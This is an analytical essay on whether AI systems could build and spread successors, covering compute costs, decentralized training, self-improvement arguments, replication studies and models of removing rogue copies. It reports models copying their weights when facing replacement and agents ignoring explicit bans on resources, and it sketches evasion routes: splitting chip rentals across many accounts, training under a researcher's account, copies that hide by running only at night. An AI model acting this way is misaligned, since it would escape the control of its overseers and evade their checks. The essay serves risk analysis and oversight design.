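This calculation assumes that the chips never fail and that the maker already has the data and a method that works. Chips fail often at this scale. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. The $140 million also excludes the cost of experiments. If the final run used only 10% of the total compute for research and development, as one estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggested, the total cost would be about $1.4 billion. A system that could follow a proven method would avoid much of that extra cost.

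### How quickly the cost falls

The $140 million cost would fall as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. After two years at that rate, the same result would take 36 times less compute. The 10,000 chips would finish in eight days instead of 290, at a cost of about $4 million. A maker with only 1,000 chips would need 80 days.

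Ho and colleagues reached this estimate by combining the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same method, to measure how much compute alone contributes. Doubling the compute added about 0.12 points. At the frontier, better methods and data added about 0.30 points a year with compute held fixed. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take two and a half doublings, or roughly a sixfold increase.

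The estimate depends heavily on which models are compared. The first and second generations of Llama models imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year respectively, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Other measures also differ. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training together is tenfold a year.

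| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Time on 10,000 chips after two years | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low end of Ho and colleagues' range | 290 days | $140 million |
| 2.5-fold | Time needed to match GPT-2 | 46 days | $22 million |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 8 days | $4 million |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 3 days | $1.4 million |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho and colleagues' range | 3 hours | $56,000 |

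The central estimate also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers, in which one method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. The run in the worked example shrinks from 10²⁶ operations to less than 3 × 10²⁴. If many recent methods work best at large scale, they would save less on the smaller run, and reaching the same ability would cost more than $4 million.

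Experiments at small scale do show slower gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, which is less than a doubling each year. The experiments covered only the initial training on text, so they don't measure any gains from reinforcement learning.

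The need for data is an obstacle for a system working alone, which could download the public collections that Patel and Han used but not the private data that leading companies buy or produce. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which is sceptical of the highest estimates of that progress, argues that the core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. If so, a system that knew every published algorithm would still lack most of what makes current training efficient.

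Matching a model that already exists may be much easier. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the compute needed to do so falls far faster than sixfold a year, though one calculation in the accompanying discussion puts the yearly fall in cost at 16- to 26-fold for several levels of ability. But these savings don't help a system trying to surpass itself. Suppose Alder runs on a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train. In two years, with $4 million, it might train a model about as good as its own from random weights. It would do better to copy its existing weights, which costs almost nothing, and spend the money on further training.

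### A system outside its developer

The ten thousand chips needed for the run of 10²⁶ operations are less than 0.1% of the world's supply. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put that supply at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, of which the largest single data centre held about 300,000. But a system operating outside its developer would own none of these chips. It would have to rent them, perhaps with money it earned, or take them from their owners.

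A customer can easily rent a server with eight chips for a few hundred dollars a day, sometimes with hardly any check on who is paying. Renting 10,000 chips in one place is harder, because the provider has to set aside part of a data centre for months and has reason to check that the customer can pay. An AI system could split the order among 1,250 accounts with eight chips each, but it would then have to link machines across many sites or run 1,250 suspiciously similar jobs at one provider.

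The system could replicate itself and use the copies' earnings to pay for improvement. Suppose each copy made $100 a day after paying for its own chips. A thousand copies would need almost four years to save $140 million, but only about 40 days to save $4 million. The $100 is an invented figure, and no experiment has shown a large group of unsupervised copies earning a steady profit. Banks and customers could also notice the payments from a thousand copies trading at once.

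To steal the hardware, an AI system would have to break into more than a thousand eight-chip servers and keep control of them for months. Palisade's test targets were deliberately weak and already had suitable chips, but outside the laboratory such chips are expensive and in demand. Their owners would see slower jobs or an unexplained bill and could switch the machines off. The system could save its progress and resume elsewhere, but it would first have to find more chips.

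Large clusters are also hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to about 7 megawatts before cooling, as much as several thousand homes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* describes central clusters as "easily detectable" and held by only a few organisations. This visibility protects people only while training needs a large cluster for a long time. A provider would have many chances to ask questions during a 290-day run, but an eight-day run might end before anyone had read the first invoice.

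### Training on scattered machines

An AI system would not need a large cluster if it could use many small groups of chips in different places, but slow communication between them makes this difficult. During ordinary training, the chips work on different pieces of text and must combine their corrections to the weights after every step. Data centres have special cables for this, while a home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, exchanging the corrections for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, would take eight days after each step. Epoch AI calculates that the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

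Researchers have greatly reduced this traffic. In one method, DiLoCo, each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps before exchanging corrections, and the resulting model is only slightly worse. Other methods send rounded numbers or only the largest corrections. A different approach divides the model's layers among machines, so no machine needs enough memory for all the weights.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (July 2026) reported in *Agora* on a public run that used the layered approach. Over 40 days, 330 machines trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Most of the machines had consumer graphics chips and ordinary internet connections, and their owners could join or leave at any time. The software recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The run processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s with the same nominal chip power would have, and the model came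 close to the quality of a centrally trained one.

The run took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, nearly 4,000 times fewer than 10²⁶. At the same pace, those 330 machines would need more than 400 years to train a leading model. *Covenant-72B (2026)* describes a larger project that trained a 72-billion-weight model over ordinary internet links, again with open participation. It reports results competitive with centrally trained models of similar scale, although the models differed in data and training methods.

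Templar, the network behind that model, was the largest of its kind that Epoch AI found in December 2025. Its effective speed was 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take three and a half years. But if efficiency improved sixfold a year for two years, Templar could train an equally capable model in about 36 days without adding chips.

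This calculation ignores the extra compute needed when the work is split up. With DiLoCo, eight groups of machines need about 1.5 times as much compute as one group to get the same result. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 separate groups would need about six times as much compute as one cluster. That would turn the 36 days into seven months, though nobody has tested DiLoCo at anything like that size.

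The compute used in these networks' largest runs has been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates held, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they can keep growing so quickly and thinks they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is less than 10²⁶, but it is seven times what the worked example needs after two years of sixfold annual gains.

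People organised all of these projects, and other people chose to lend their machines. An AI system would have to attract volunteers, pay them or take over their computers. The public run in *Agora* also depended on central services operated by Pluralis, the company behind it. One service decided which machines could join, and others saved the model's progress. Pluralis could have stopped the run by switching these services off. However, Avraham and colleagues say the basic training software works without them, and they have published the code. An AI system that controlled all the machines itself would have less need for a service that decides which ones can join.

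Scattered machines are better suited to further training than to training a model from scratch. In reinforcement learning, most of the work is attempting tasks. A machine can do this with a slightly outdated version of the model, then send its attempts to a smaller group of machines that updates the weights. The American company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-weight model this way in a project called INTELLECT-2, with more than 800 machines producing the attempts. According to Epoch AI, those machines used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the weights.

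A population of copies already resembles this arrangement. The copies could attempt tasks on the machines where they run, and a few larger machines could train the next version on the results. The system would still need reliable scores for the attempts, so the method would favour tasks that a computer can check. No published experiment shows an AI system organising such a network by itself, but doing so would take far less hardware than training a leading model.

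### A system inside its developer

An AI developer already has the chips installed and pays for them. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At that rate, $140 million is a little more than a day's spending, and $4 million is less than an hour's. Agents at the company already start and repair training jobs. Whether they could build a successor therefore depends on their abilities and on who has to approve their use of the hardware.

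If the company lets its AI systems design and train the next model, compute is no barrier to a successor, because the company wants a better model and would supply the compute. The remaining physical limit would be the research bottleneck, since even a very large company has a limited number of chips for experiments.

An unauthorised successor is harder to judge. Using 10,000 chips for 290 days would deprive other teams of hardware they were waiting for, and somebody would probably ask why. A short run of further training would be less noticeable, because one more experiment with no obvious result would look normal among the company's other failures. An agent with permission to start experiments might not need to break a rule. It could train an altered model under the account of the researcher who had assigned it a different task.

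Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that every AI company log each job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the user, the model and the data. They designed the log to verify an agreed slowdown, but it could also help a company find training that nobody had approved. For that, the log would have to record whether a job came from a researcher or from an agent using the researcher's account.

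Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version would not withstand a determined effort to cheat, but they estimate that additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to verify a slowdown. But a 6% error across all of Anthropic's compute would amount to roughly $2.4 billion a year at the current rate of spending, enough for 17 runs of 10²⁶ operations. To catch a single unapproved run, a company would have to check individual jobs, not just the totals.

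Anthropic has begun to publish some of the relevant information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute and how well it oversees its agents. The two measures matter most together, because a company may know how many chips each team uses without knowing which jobs its agents started or whether a person understood those jobs beforehand.

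### A barrier or a delay?

For a system operating outside its developer, how much compute limits it depends on the successor it tries to make. Compute hardly limits a system that only alters an open-weight model, because the chips that run the model can also do much of the work of altering it. Compute would delay a system that tried to train a new model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2026. With $1 million to spend, it would have to wait less than three years if efficiency improved sixfold a year, and more than five years if efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year.

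Surpassing the best models of the day is harder because those models keep improving. Developers benefit from better methods too, and can run them on far more chips. An outside system with a fixed budget would fall further behind if companies kept enlarging their training runs. But Kaplan's figures suggest that the leading models have recently improved largely through better methods, which reduces the advantage of having the most chips. According to IT之家, though, McCandlish stressed that compute remains an important foundation of AI research and development. A system without compute would struggle to discover such methods.

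This matters for plans that rely on watching large clusters. backslashN worries that unmonitored chips may soon be enough to train dangerous models, or may be enough already. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a model of the same ability would still take 10²⁶ operations. Nesov's reply is sound for a model trained in 2026, but if the requirement falls sixfold a year, it would be below 3 × 10²⁴ two years later. Templar's 2025 network could then train such a model in a little over a month, or in several months if splitting up the work wastes as much compute as Epoch AI's extrapolation suggests.

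## Would an AI system want a successor, and would the successor share its aims?

An AI system that had the resources to build a successor might still have no reason to do so. In theory, almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to improve itself, but also a reason to hesitate, because the improved version might pursue a different goal. Experiments have tested why models copy themselves far more than why they might improve themselves. Some models make more copies than a task needs, and a few have tried to copy their weights when they faced replacement. For now, if an AI system builds a successor, the most likely reason is that its developer told it to.

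Words such as "want" and "fear" mean here that a system acts as if it had those feelings, because it chooses the actions that best serve some goal. The arguments below don't depend on whether it feels anything.

### Why almost any goal could lead to self-improvement

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and improve themselves. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrated them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

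A robot built to play chess has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself, because more computers would help it play better. It has an unusually strong reason to improve the way it learns, because a single improvement would help it in every future game.

Omohundro thought this was dangerous for the robot, because a change that slightly altered its goal would also last, and the robot would then behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to guard their goals. He did not expect barriers to stop them. If designers gave a system an aversion to altering its own code, for example, it could build a separate agent to do the forbidden work.

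According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a system gains protection by spreading copies of itself over many places, because losing any one of them matters less. But the original system would still try to survive, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of its copies' commitment.

Omohundro's argument assumes that a system has a stable goal that lasts beyond the task at hand. He defended this assumption with an idea from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste money, and others can exploit this. A system that examined itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as if it had one consistent goal.

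That may describe how a self-improving system would end up, but it applies less to how one would start. Today's agents get most of their goals from instructions that change with each task. If Alder, the bug-fixing agent, has to repair one fault by this afternoon, a better search tool would help, but a successor that took 12 months to train would arrive too late. An instruction to keep a service running indefinitely gives an agent a much stronger reason to plan ahead.

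Others still defend the general argument. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any aim. It adds that they may not change in ways people would like.

### Why a system might refuse

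In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues that AI systems would fear more capable successors for the same reasons people usually give for fearing advanced AI. A highly capable system can have any goal, good or bad. Whatever its goal, it has reasons to protect itself and gather resources. And nobody knows how to make sure that it has the intended goal.

An AI system could train its successor with the same objective function, the formula that scored its own behaviour during training, but Salib explains why the successor might still not share its aims. In his example, a system is trained to make paper clips. If it earned its rewards by bending metal, it may have come to value bending metal for its own sake. It then trains a successor with the same formula, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor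 scores higher on the formula, but the first system now has a stronger rival for the world's metal. To pass on what it values, the first system would have to find that aim among billions of weights, which people cannot yet do either.

Real systems have shown this kind of mismatch. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI system for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers then put the system somewhere with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, though half were useless.

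The danger to the original depends on how it makes the successor. Training a new model or training the old one further can produce new aims. An identical copy has the same aims, but the copies could still compete if the aim refers to the system itself, such as "maximise the metal that I bend". Running the same weights on faster chips is safer still, although Salib thinks that a large increase in speed alone could change a system's priorities. His argument therefore applies much less to copying than to improvement.

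#### The order in which abilities arrive

In Salib's account, whether an AI system hesitates to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and making sure that a successor shares its aims. The order of the last two matters most. A system pauses if it recognises the danger before it can control a successor's aims, but it has no reason to stop if it can control them first.

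Salib expects AI systems to recognize the danger of a more capable successor before they can build one or control its aims, because recognition is the easiest of the three. Most people can understand why a more capable AI system might be dangerous, but few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved the problem of controlling its aims. GPT-4 could already explain the danger, including the danger to an AI system from its own successor, although it did not seem very good at AI research. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if AI systems can influence it, and that people will then have time to solve the control problem themselves.

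### Would the reasons for caution work?

Salib was right about the order of the first two abilities, since models could explain the danger well before they could do much AI research. There is no sign yet of the pause he predicted, because AI has been speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This does not refute the prediction, because people still direct that work. But it does show that a model can understand the dangers of successors well enough to write a good essay about them and still repair the code that trains one.

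A system might also improve itself carelessly. It could try a hundred forms of further training and keep the version with the highest score, without considering what that version would aim for. Salib replies that chance improvements are less reliable than deliberate research. This reply is reasonable for a leading model, but weaker for a modest successor that only has to do better on tasks a computer can score.

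Competition could make building a successor worth the risk even for a careful system. Suppose a developer plans to replace a system, and the system's aims have a 10% chance of surviving if it does nothing. If a successor it built would have a 30% chance of sharing those aims, building one is the better bet, even though the successor probably wouldn't share them.

Salib suggests that AI systems could escape such races more easily than people can. They might show one another their code, identical copies might predict one another's decisions, and at first only a few systems might be able to improve themselves. But companies now run very large numbers of copies, and showing code helps little if the aims are hidden in weights that no one can interpret. Salib acknowledges that this could be a hard problem.

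He also suggests that AI systems might stop people from building more capable ones, by spoiling research data or adding bugs to code. This could delay a dangerous successor, but a developer whose systems secretly sabotage its research has already lost control of them.

A simple aim, such as making paper clips, might be easier for a system to verify in its successor than something like the full range of human values. If so, this caution would restrain systems with humane aims more than systems with simple ones. This is uncertain, because even a simple aim can be hard to find in a model's weights.

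None of this matters much if a company tells its system to build the successor. If Alder's owners instruct it to train a better bug-fixer and it complies, it needs no drive to improve. Salib accepts that people could push AI past human ability without help from a self-improving system. He also treats AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals as a separate and serious danger, because people could use them to improve AI and the tools would have none of the hesitation he describes.

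### A successor whose reasoning the original cannot trust

Salib's problem arises because a trained model's aims are hard to read. A mathematical version of it arises even if the aims are written out in full. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 in their work on "tiling agents", which are agents whose important properties repeat from one version to the next, as tiles repeat across a floor. Their agents reason by formal proof, and the difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, follows in six steps:

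1. A system takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. It does this within a fixed set of axioms and rules, called T.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same policy and also uses T, but finds proofs faster.
3. It cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance. If it could work them out itself, it would hardly need the successor.
4. So it tries a general argument: the successor will act only when T proves that the action is safe, and therefore all its actions will be safe.
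5. This argument assumes that whatever T proves about safety is true. Because the system relies only on what it can prove, it needs a proof of that assumption within T.
6. Löb's theorem, which the mathematician Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks this proof. T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only when T can already prove the statement itself.

A false statement such as 0 = 1 shows why. "If T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to saying that T never proves that 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent, or free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The original can therefore accept each proof it finds, but it cannot approve in advance all the proofs its successor might find.

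The system could approve a successor that used a weaker set of axioms than its own set, T, because T can prove that some weaker sets are reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker set for its own successor, and so on. Each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what a self-improving system needs. Limiting the system's memory and speed does not solve the problem either, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with limited resources.

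#### What later work resolved

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but its absence does not show that trust is justified. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first basic results showing that trust is justified for agents that choose whatever has the best expected outcome. These agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent acts as it would have committed itself to act before learning its situation.

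The simplest result assumes that the agent chooses one plan in advance to cover every possible situation, and that the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it works inside. For any plan in which the agent rewires itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without rewiring. Both plans have the same expected outcome, so the agent never has a positive reason to rewire itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has settled everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

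They also studied an agent that makes each decision as it arises and doesn't know what it will decide later. This agent also has no reason to rewire itself, but only under much stronger assumptions. Each act of rewiring can change only one response to one situation, limits they call "obviously severe". The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have picked one.

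Later work removed the logical barrier for one class of agents but has not shown when a realistic agent should trust a more capable successor. The theorems also keep the agent's goal fixed, so they do not address new aims that emerge in training. Demski has since moved towards modelling what happens at leading AI companies, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. In this model, one idealised reasoner represents human scientific progress and another represents AI progress, and he asks when one should trust the other.

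Today's models do not need a proof before they act, so Löb's theorem would not stop Alder from training a successor. The theorem matters more to anyone who hopes a careful system could guarantee the safety of all its descendants. Even if its goals and rules were written out in full, a system that relied only on proof could not guarantee the safety of a successor that used the same rules.

### What tests of motive have found

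In most studies of replication, researchers have told models to copy themselves. They have not tested propensity, Air and colleagues' term for whether a model would try unprompted.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether AI agents would replicate without being told to. They gave 21 models realistic jobs on a cluster, a group of computers that share work. In one job, the agent had to keep an online service responding within 50 milliseconds while demand rose, and it could add copies of its own service with one command. The researchers recorded how often each model made more copies than it needed. They concluded that more than half of the models showed a marked tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

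| Model | Trials with more copies than needed | Copies made in ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 10 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 38 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 10 | 32 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 8 of 10 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 10 of 10 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 of 10 | 66 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both made copies in every trial, but Claude made two each time and Qwen averaged almost seven. GPT-4o made too many copies in only one trial, so that trial probably accounts for about half of its total. Letting a model reason before acting seemed to reduce excess copying, although a difference of two trials in ten could easily be due to chance.

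These results are weaker evidence of a drive to replicate than the word "uncontrolled" suggests. Adding copies is the normal way to handle heavy demand, and the job required it. The cluster's software made the copies, and they stayed on machines the operators controlled. A model that adds seven copies when two would do may simply be a poor judge of how many it needs.

The tests with conflicting instructions are more informative. When Zhang and colleagues also told the agents not to use the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, and o4-mini made them in two trials instead of nine. Qwen3-32B still made them in nine trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many copies, but it put the job ahead of an explicit ban. This behavior fits Omohundro's argument in a limited way, because the copies served the goal the agent had been given.

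There is less evidence of a desire to survive in these results. When the job included a threat of shutdown, all four models tested made fewer copies than they did without the threat. Zhang and colleagues still warn that pressure to survive may trigger aggressive replication. They also tested a job in which the agent had to keep a service running under threat of termination, and Qwen3-32B scored above 0.70 on their 0-to-1 risk scale in both jobs.

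Older tests put models under more direct pressure. According to Air and colleagues, Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers after learning that they would be replaced. The result shows that a threat of replacement can prompt an attempt, but because researchers set up the threat, it doesn't show how often a model would face one in ordinary use.

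The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, had seen no evidence by December 2025 of a model trying to replicate without instructions. The findings are compatible, because the institute was looking for attempts that the task gave no reason for, whereas the other researchers created a reason to copy. The institute's finding is reassuring about the models it had examined by then, but it does not cover the stronger models of 2026 or systems under the kind of pressure that Meinke and colleagues applied.

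All of this evidence is about copying. A copy keeps the original's weights, so Salib's reasons for caution hardly apply to it. A model that copied itself under threat might still hesitate to train a successor. The tests therefore do not show whether Omohundro or Salib is right about improvement.

### What a successor inherits

Whether a successor shares its maker's aims depends partly on what it learns from its maker in training. Developers often train a new model on text that an older one produced, which can pass on more than skills. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning.

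*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and then ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. Nothing in the data mentions cats, but when the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers with something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The paper reports that the effect appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that researchers have also found it in small open-weight models from Alibaba and Google.

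The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same original model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). It can also occur between different models if the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions. The teacher may not have to write the data, since in one variant researchers use its preferences to select examples from an existing collection.

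A student may acquire different traits from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often become more likely to show a related trait as well as, or instead of, the original one. The related traits form clusters, so the change is not random. A successor could therefore drift from its maker's preferences while still being influenced by them.

These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, such as a favourite animal or colour, and a lasting aim might not pass on as easily. The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of further training that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. If that is correct, the effect might be weak or absent when a company trains all of a model's weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its training service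 works, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the GPT results depend on LoRA.

This kind of transfer matters most if Alder makes a successor by further training. If Alder produced the training data, the data might reinforce some of Alder's habits. The transfer is less likely in a new model trained from random weights, because that model shares no original model with Alder.

This weakens Salib's argument slightly, because a successor might keep some of its maker's traits without any special effort. But it gives the maker no control over which ones. It also makes the problem harder for people, because they cannot rule out an inherited fault by reading the training data, which in the cat experiment contained only numbers.

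### Small faults over many generations

Anthropic warns that rare misalignment could compound as models build their successors, but it also describes two hopeful possibilities. The models might be well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to find safety methods that people have not. Or they might be wise enough to pause for the sake of people. Salib also predicts a pause, but one meant to protect the AI systems' own aims.

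Misbehavior can become more or less common over successive generations, depending on whether each round of training and testing removes more faults than it adds. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000. If each successor misbehaves 1.5 times as often as the model that built it, the rate after ten generations is about one task in 17. If each successor misbehaves 0.8 times as often, the rate falls to about one in 9,300.

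Aims could change faster from one successor to the next if models pass on traits through training data, or if a model tests its own successor, because it may overlook faults they share. Independent tests could slow this change, but they become harder if successors learn to behave well only when somebody is watching. The rate could also vary over time, because a fault that makes a model worse at finding faults would speed up the growth of all the others.

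None of the experiments on subliminal learning described here follows a fault through a long chain of successors, so they do not show whether the fault rate would rise or fall. Anthropic warns that people might be unable to build the tools they would need to find out. Even in the simple example, the first increase is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.5 faults per 1,000 tasks, a tester would need to examine nearly 80,000 tasks from each generation and recognise every fault in them.

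## Why would recovery be difficult?

Recovery would be difficult if a faulty AI system had copied itself to machines that nobody could list, or had built successors that nobody could test. Simple models show that copies could survive a determined clean-up if they reproduce faster than people remove them. But copies could persist for years without causing a catastrophe. For people to lose control permanently, AI systems would also have to defeat every later attempt to correct them, and none has shown the ability to do so.

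People usually recover from a faulty computer system by switching it off, restoring an earlier version that worked, and fixing the cause. If Alder, the bug-fixing agent, starts deleting tests on its company's only server, this works because an engineer knows where Alder runs, has an earlier version without the fault, and has time to find the cause before the damage spreads.

The argument that recovery could fail has five premises:

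1. Once a system has copied itself widely, people have no single place to stop it, and some copies will survive a clean-up.
2. A successor may escape a fix aimed at its parent, and tests of the parent reveal little about the successor.
3. New copies and successors appear faster than people can find, understand and correct them.
4. People come to depend on the system, so stopping it costs more than they are willing to pay.
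5. AI systems become so much more capable than people that they can prevent any later correction.

Premise 5 would make recovery impossible, while premises 1 to 4 would make it slower or more expensive. Together, those four might make it so expensive that nobody would finish it.

### Copies without an off switch

Air and colleagues point out that people have to disable every copy of a system that has spread. In their experiment for Palisade Research, most of the successful copies had their own weights, so switching off the original would not have stopped them.

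Suppose that Alder has made 500 copies and that investigators have a 1% chance of missing each one. On average, they would miss five, and their chance of removing all 500 would be about 0.7% (0.99^500). To have a 61% chance of removing them all, they would need to reduce the chance of missing each copy to 0.1%. For a 95% chance, they would need to reduce it to 0.01%.

This calculation assumes that each miss is independent of the others. If all the copies use the same files and contact the same address, one search method might find either all of them or none, and the chance of removing every copy could be as high as 99%. A second search would also help. If it missed each survivor 1% of the time, the two searches together would remove all 500 copies about 95% of the time. But a copy on a machine that the investigators did not know about would probably escape both searches.

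#### Copies that reproduce

The survivors might also make new copies between searches. A simple model from the study of epidemics takes this into account:

daily change in copies = b × N × (1 − N/K) − d × N

N is the number of copies, and K is the number the available machines can hold. The spread rate, b, is how many new copies each copy makes per day when there is plenty of room. The removal rate, d, is the share of copies that people remove per day. As the machines fill up, each copy has fewer places to spread, until new copies only replace those people remove. N then settles at K × (1 − d/b).

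With K = 10,000, b = 1 and d = 0.1, the number of copies settles at 9,000. People then remove 900 copies a day, and the remaining copies make 900 new ones. The table shows what happens if people remove copies faster.

| Removal rate per day | Copies that persist |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| Above 1 | None |

People can therefore remove hundreds of copies a day forever without eliminating the population. To eliminate it, they have to remove copies faster than the population can grow when it has plenty of room. A single large clean-up works only if it removes every copy. If five copies were left and the removal rate then went back to 0.1, the population would reach 4,500 again in a little over eight days.

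Repairing the security flaws that let copies in would reduce K. In the model, halving K to 5,000 would halve the lasting population to 4,500 but not eliminate it. In practice, the repairs would probably also lower b, because each copy would have to search longer for a target.

#### How realistic are these rates?

In the Palisade experiment, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compare this with the ten days that organisations typically take to detect an intruder, according to the security company Mandiant. If copies lasted ten days on average, d would be 0.1.

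The spread rate, b, is much harder to estimate. In the third round of Palisade's tests, copies succeeded in 6% of runs. A copy that made one attempt an hour with that success rate would produce about 1.4 new copies a day, so b = 1 is plausible if easy targets with suitable chips are plentiful. Such targets are scarce outside the laboratory. If a copy took 20 days to find and take over one machine, b would be 0.05, and even the slow removal rate of 0.1 would wipe out the population.

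Mandiant's figure may also be too pessimistic, because it covers intrusions of all kinds. The owner of an expensive chip might notice within hours that somebody else's model was using it. Air and colleagues list other signs that investigators could look for, such as very large file transfers and scans of the network. They say these signs are hard to use because their agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, and because AI companies move and run large models every day.

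Both models leave out how investigators and copies would respond to each other. Investigators who capture one copy learn what to look for, and a larger population is easier to notice, so d might rise over time. Copies might change too, and one that stopped spreading and used its chip only at night would reproduce slowly but might escape every search. The models also leave out what the copies do, so they can show whether a population would persist but not whether it would cause harm.

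### A fix that does not reach the successor

Investigators who have Alder's weights file can search other machines for identical files, but this search would miss a successor because further training changes the weights. Restoring Alder's earlier weights on the company's server would also not affect a successor that one of Alder's copies had trained elsewhere.

Tests of the parent have a similar limitation. If a tester gives Alder 10,000 typical tasks and finds no fault, the tester can be 95% confident that Alder's fault rate on such tasks is below about 3 in 10,000. That bound doesn't necessarily hold for tasks unlike the ones in the test, or for a successor with different weights, so the tester has to repeat the tests for each successor.

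A company may be able to start again, because it can run the same tests on every new model and may be able to trace a fault to a cause that several generations share, such as a bad set of training examples. A successor made by a short round of further training also keeps most of what its parent learned, so tests of the parent are some guide to it, though they are a much poorer guide to a model trained from random weights. The premise that recovery would be difficult is therefore strongest for a successor that people have never had access to, and weakest for one that a developer trains on its own machines with its own records.

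A successor may also lose a fault. If a copy of Alder trains a new model on different tasks, the new model might never delete a test. Nobody could count on this, but it means that successors do not have to get worse with each generation.

### Less time to respond

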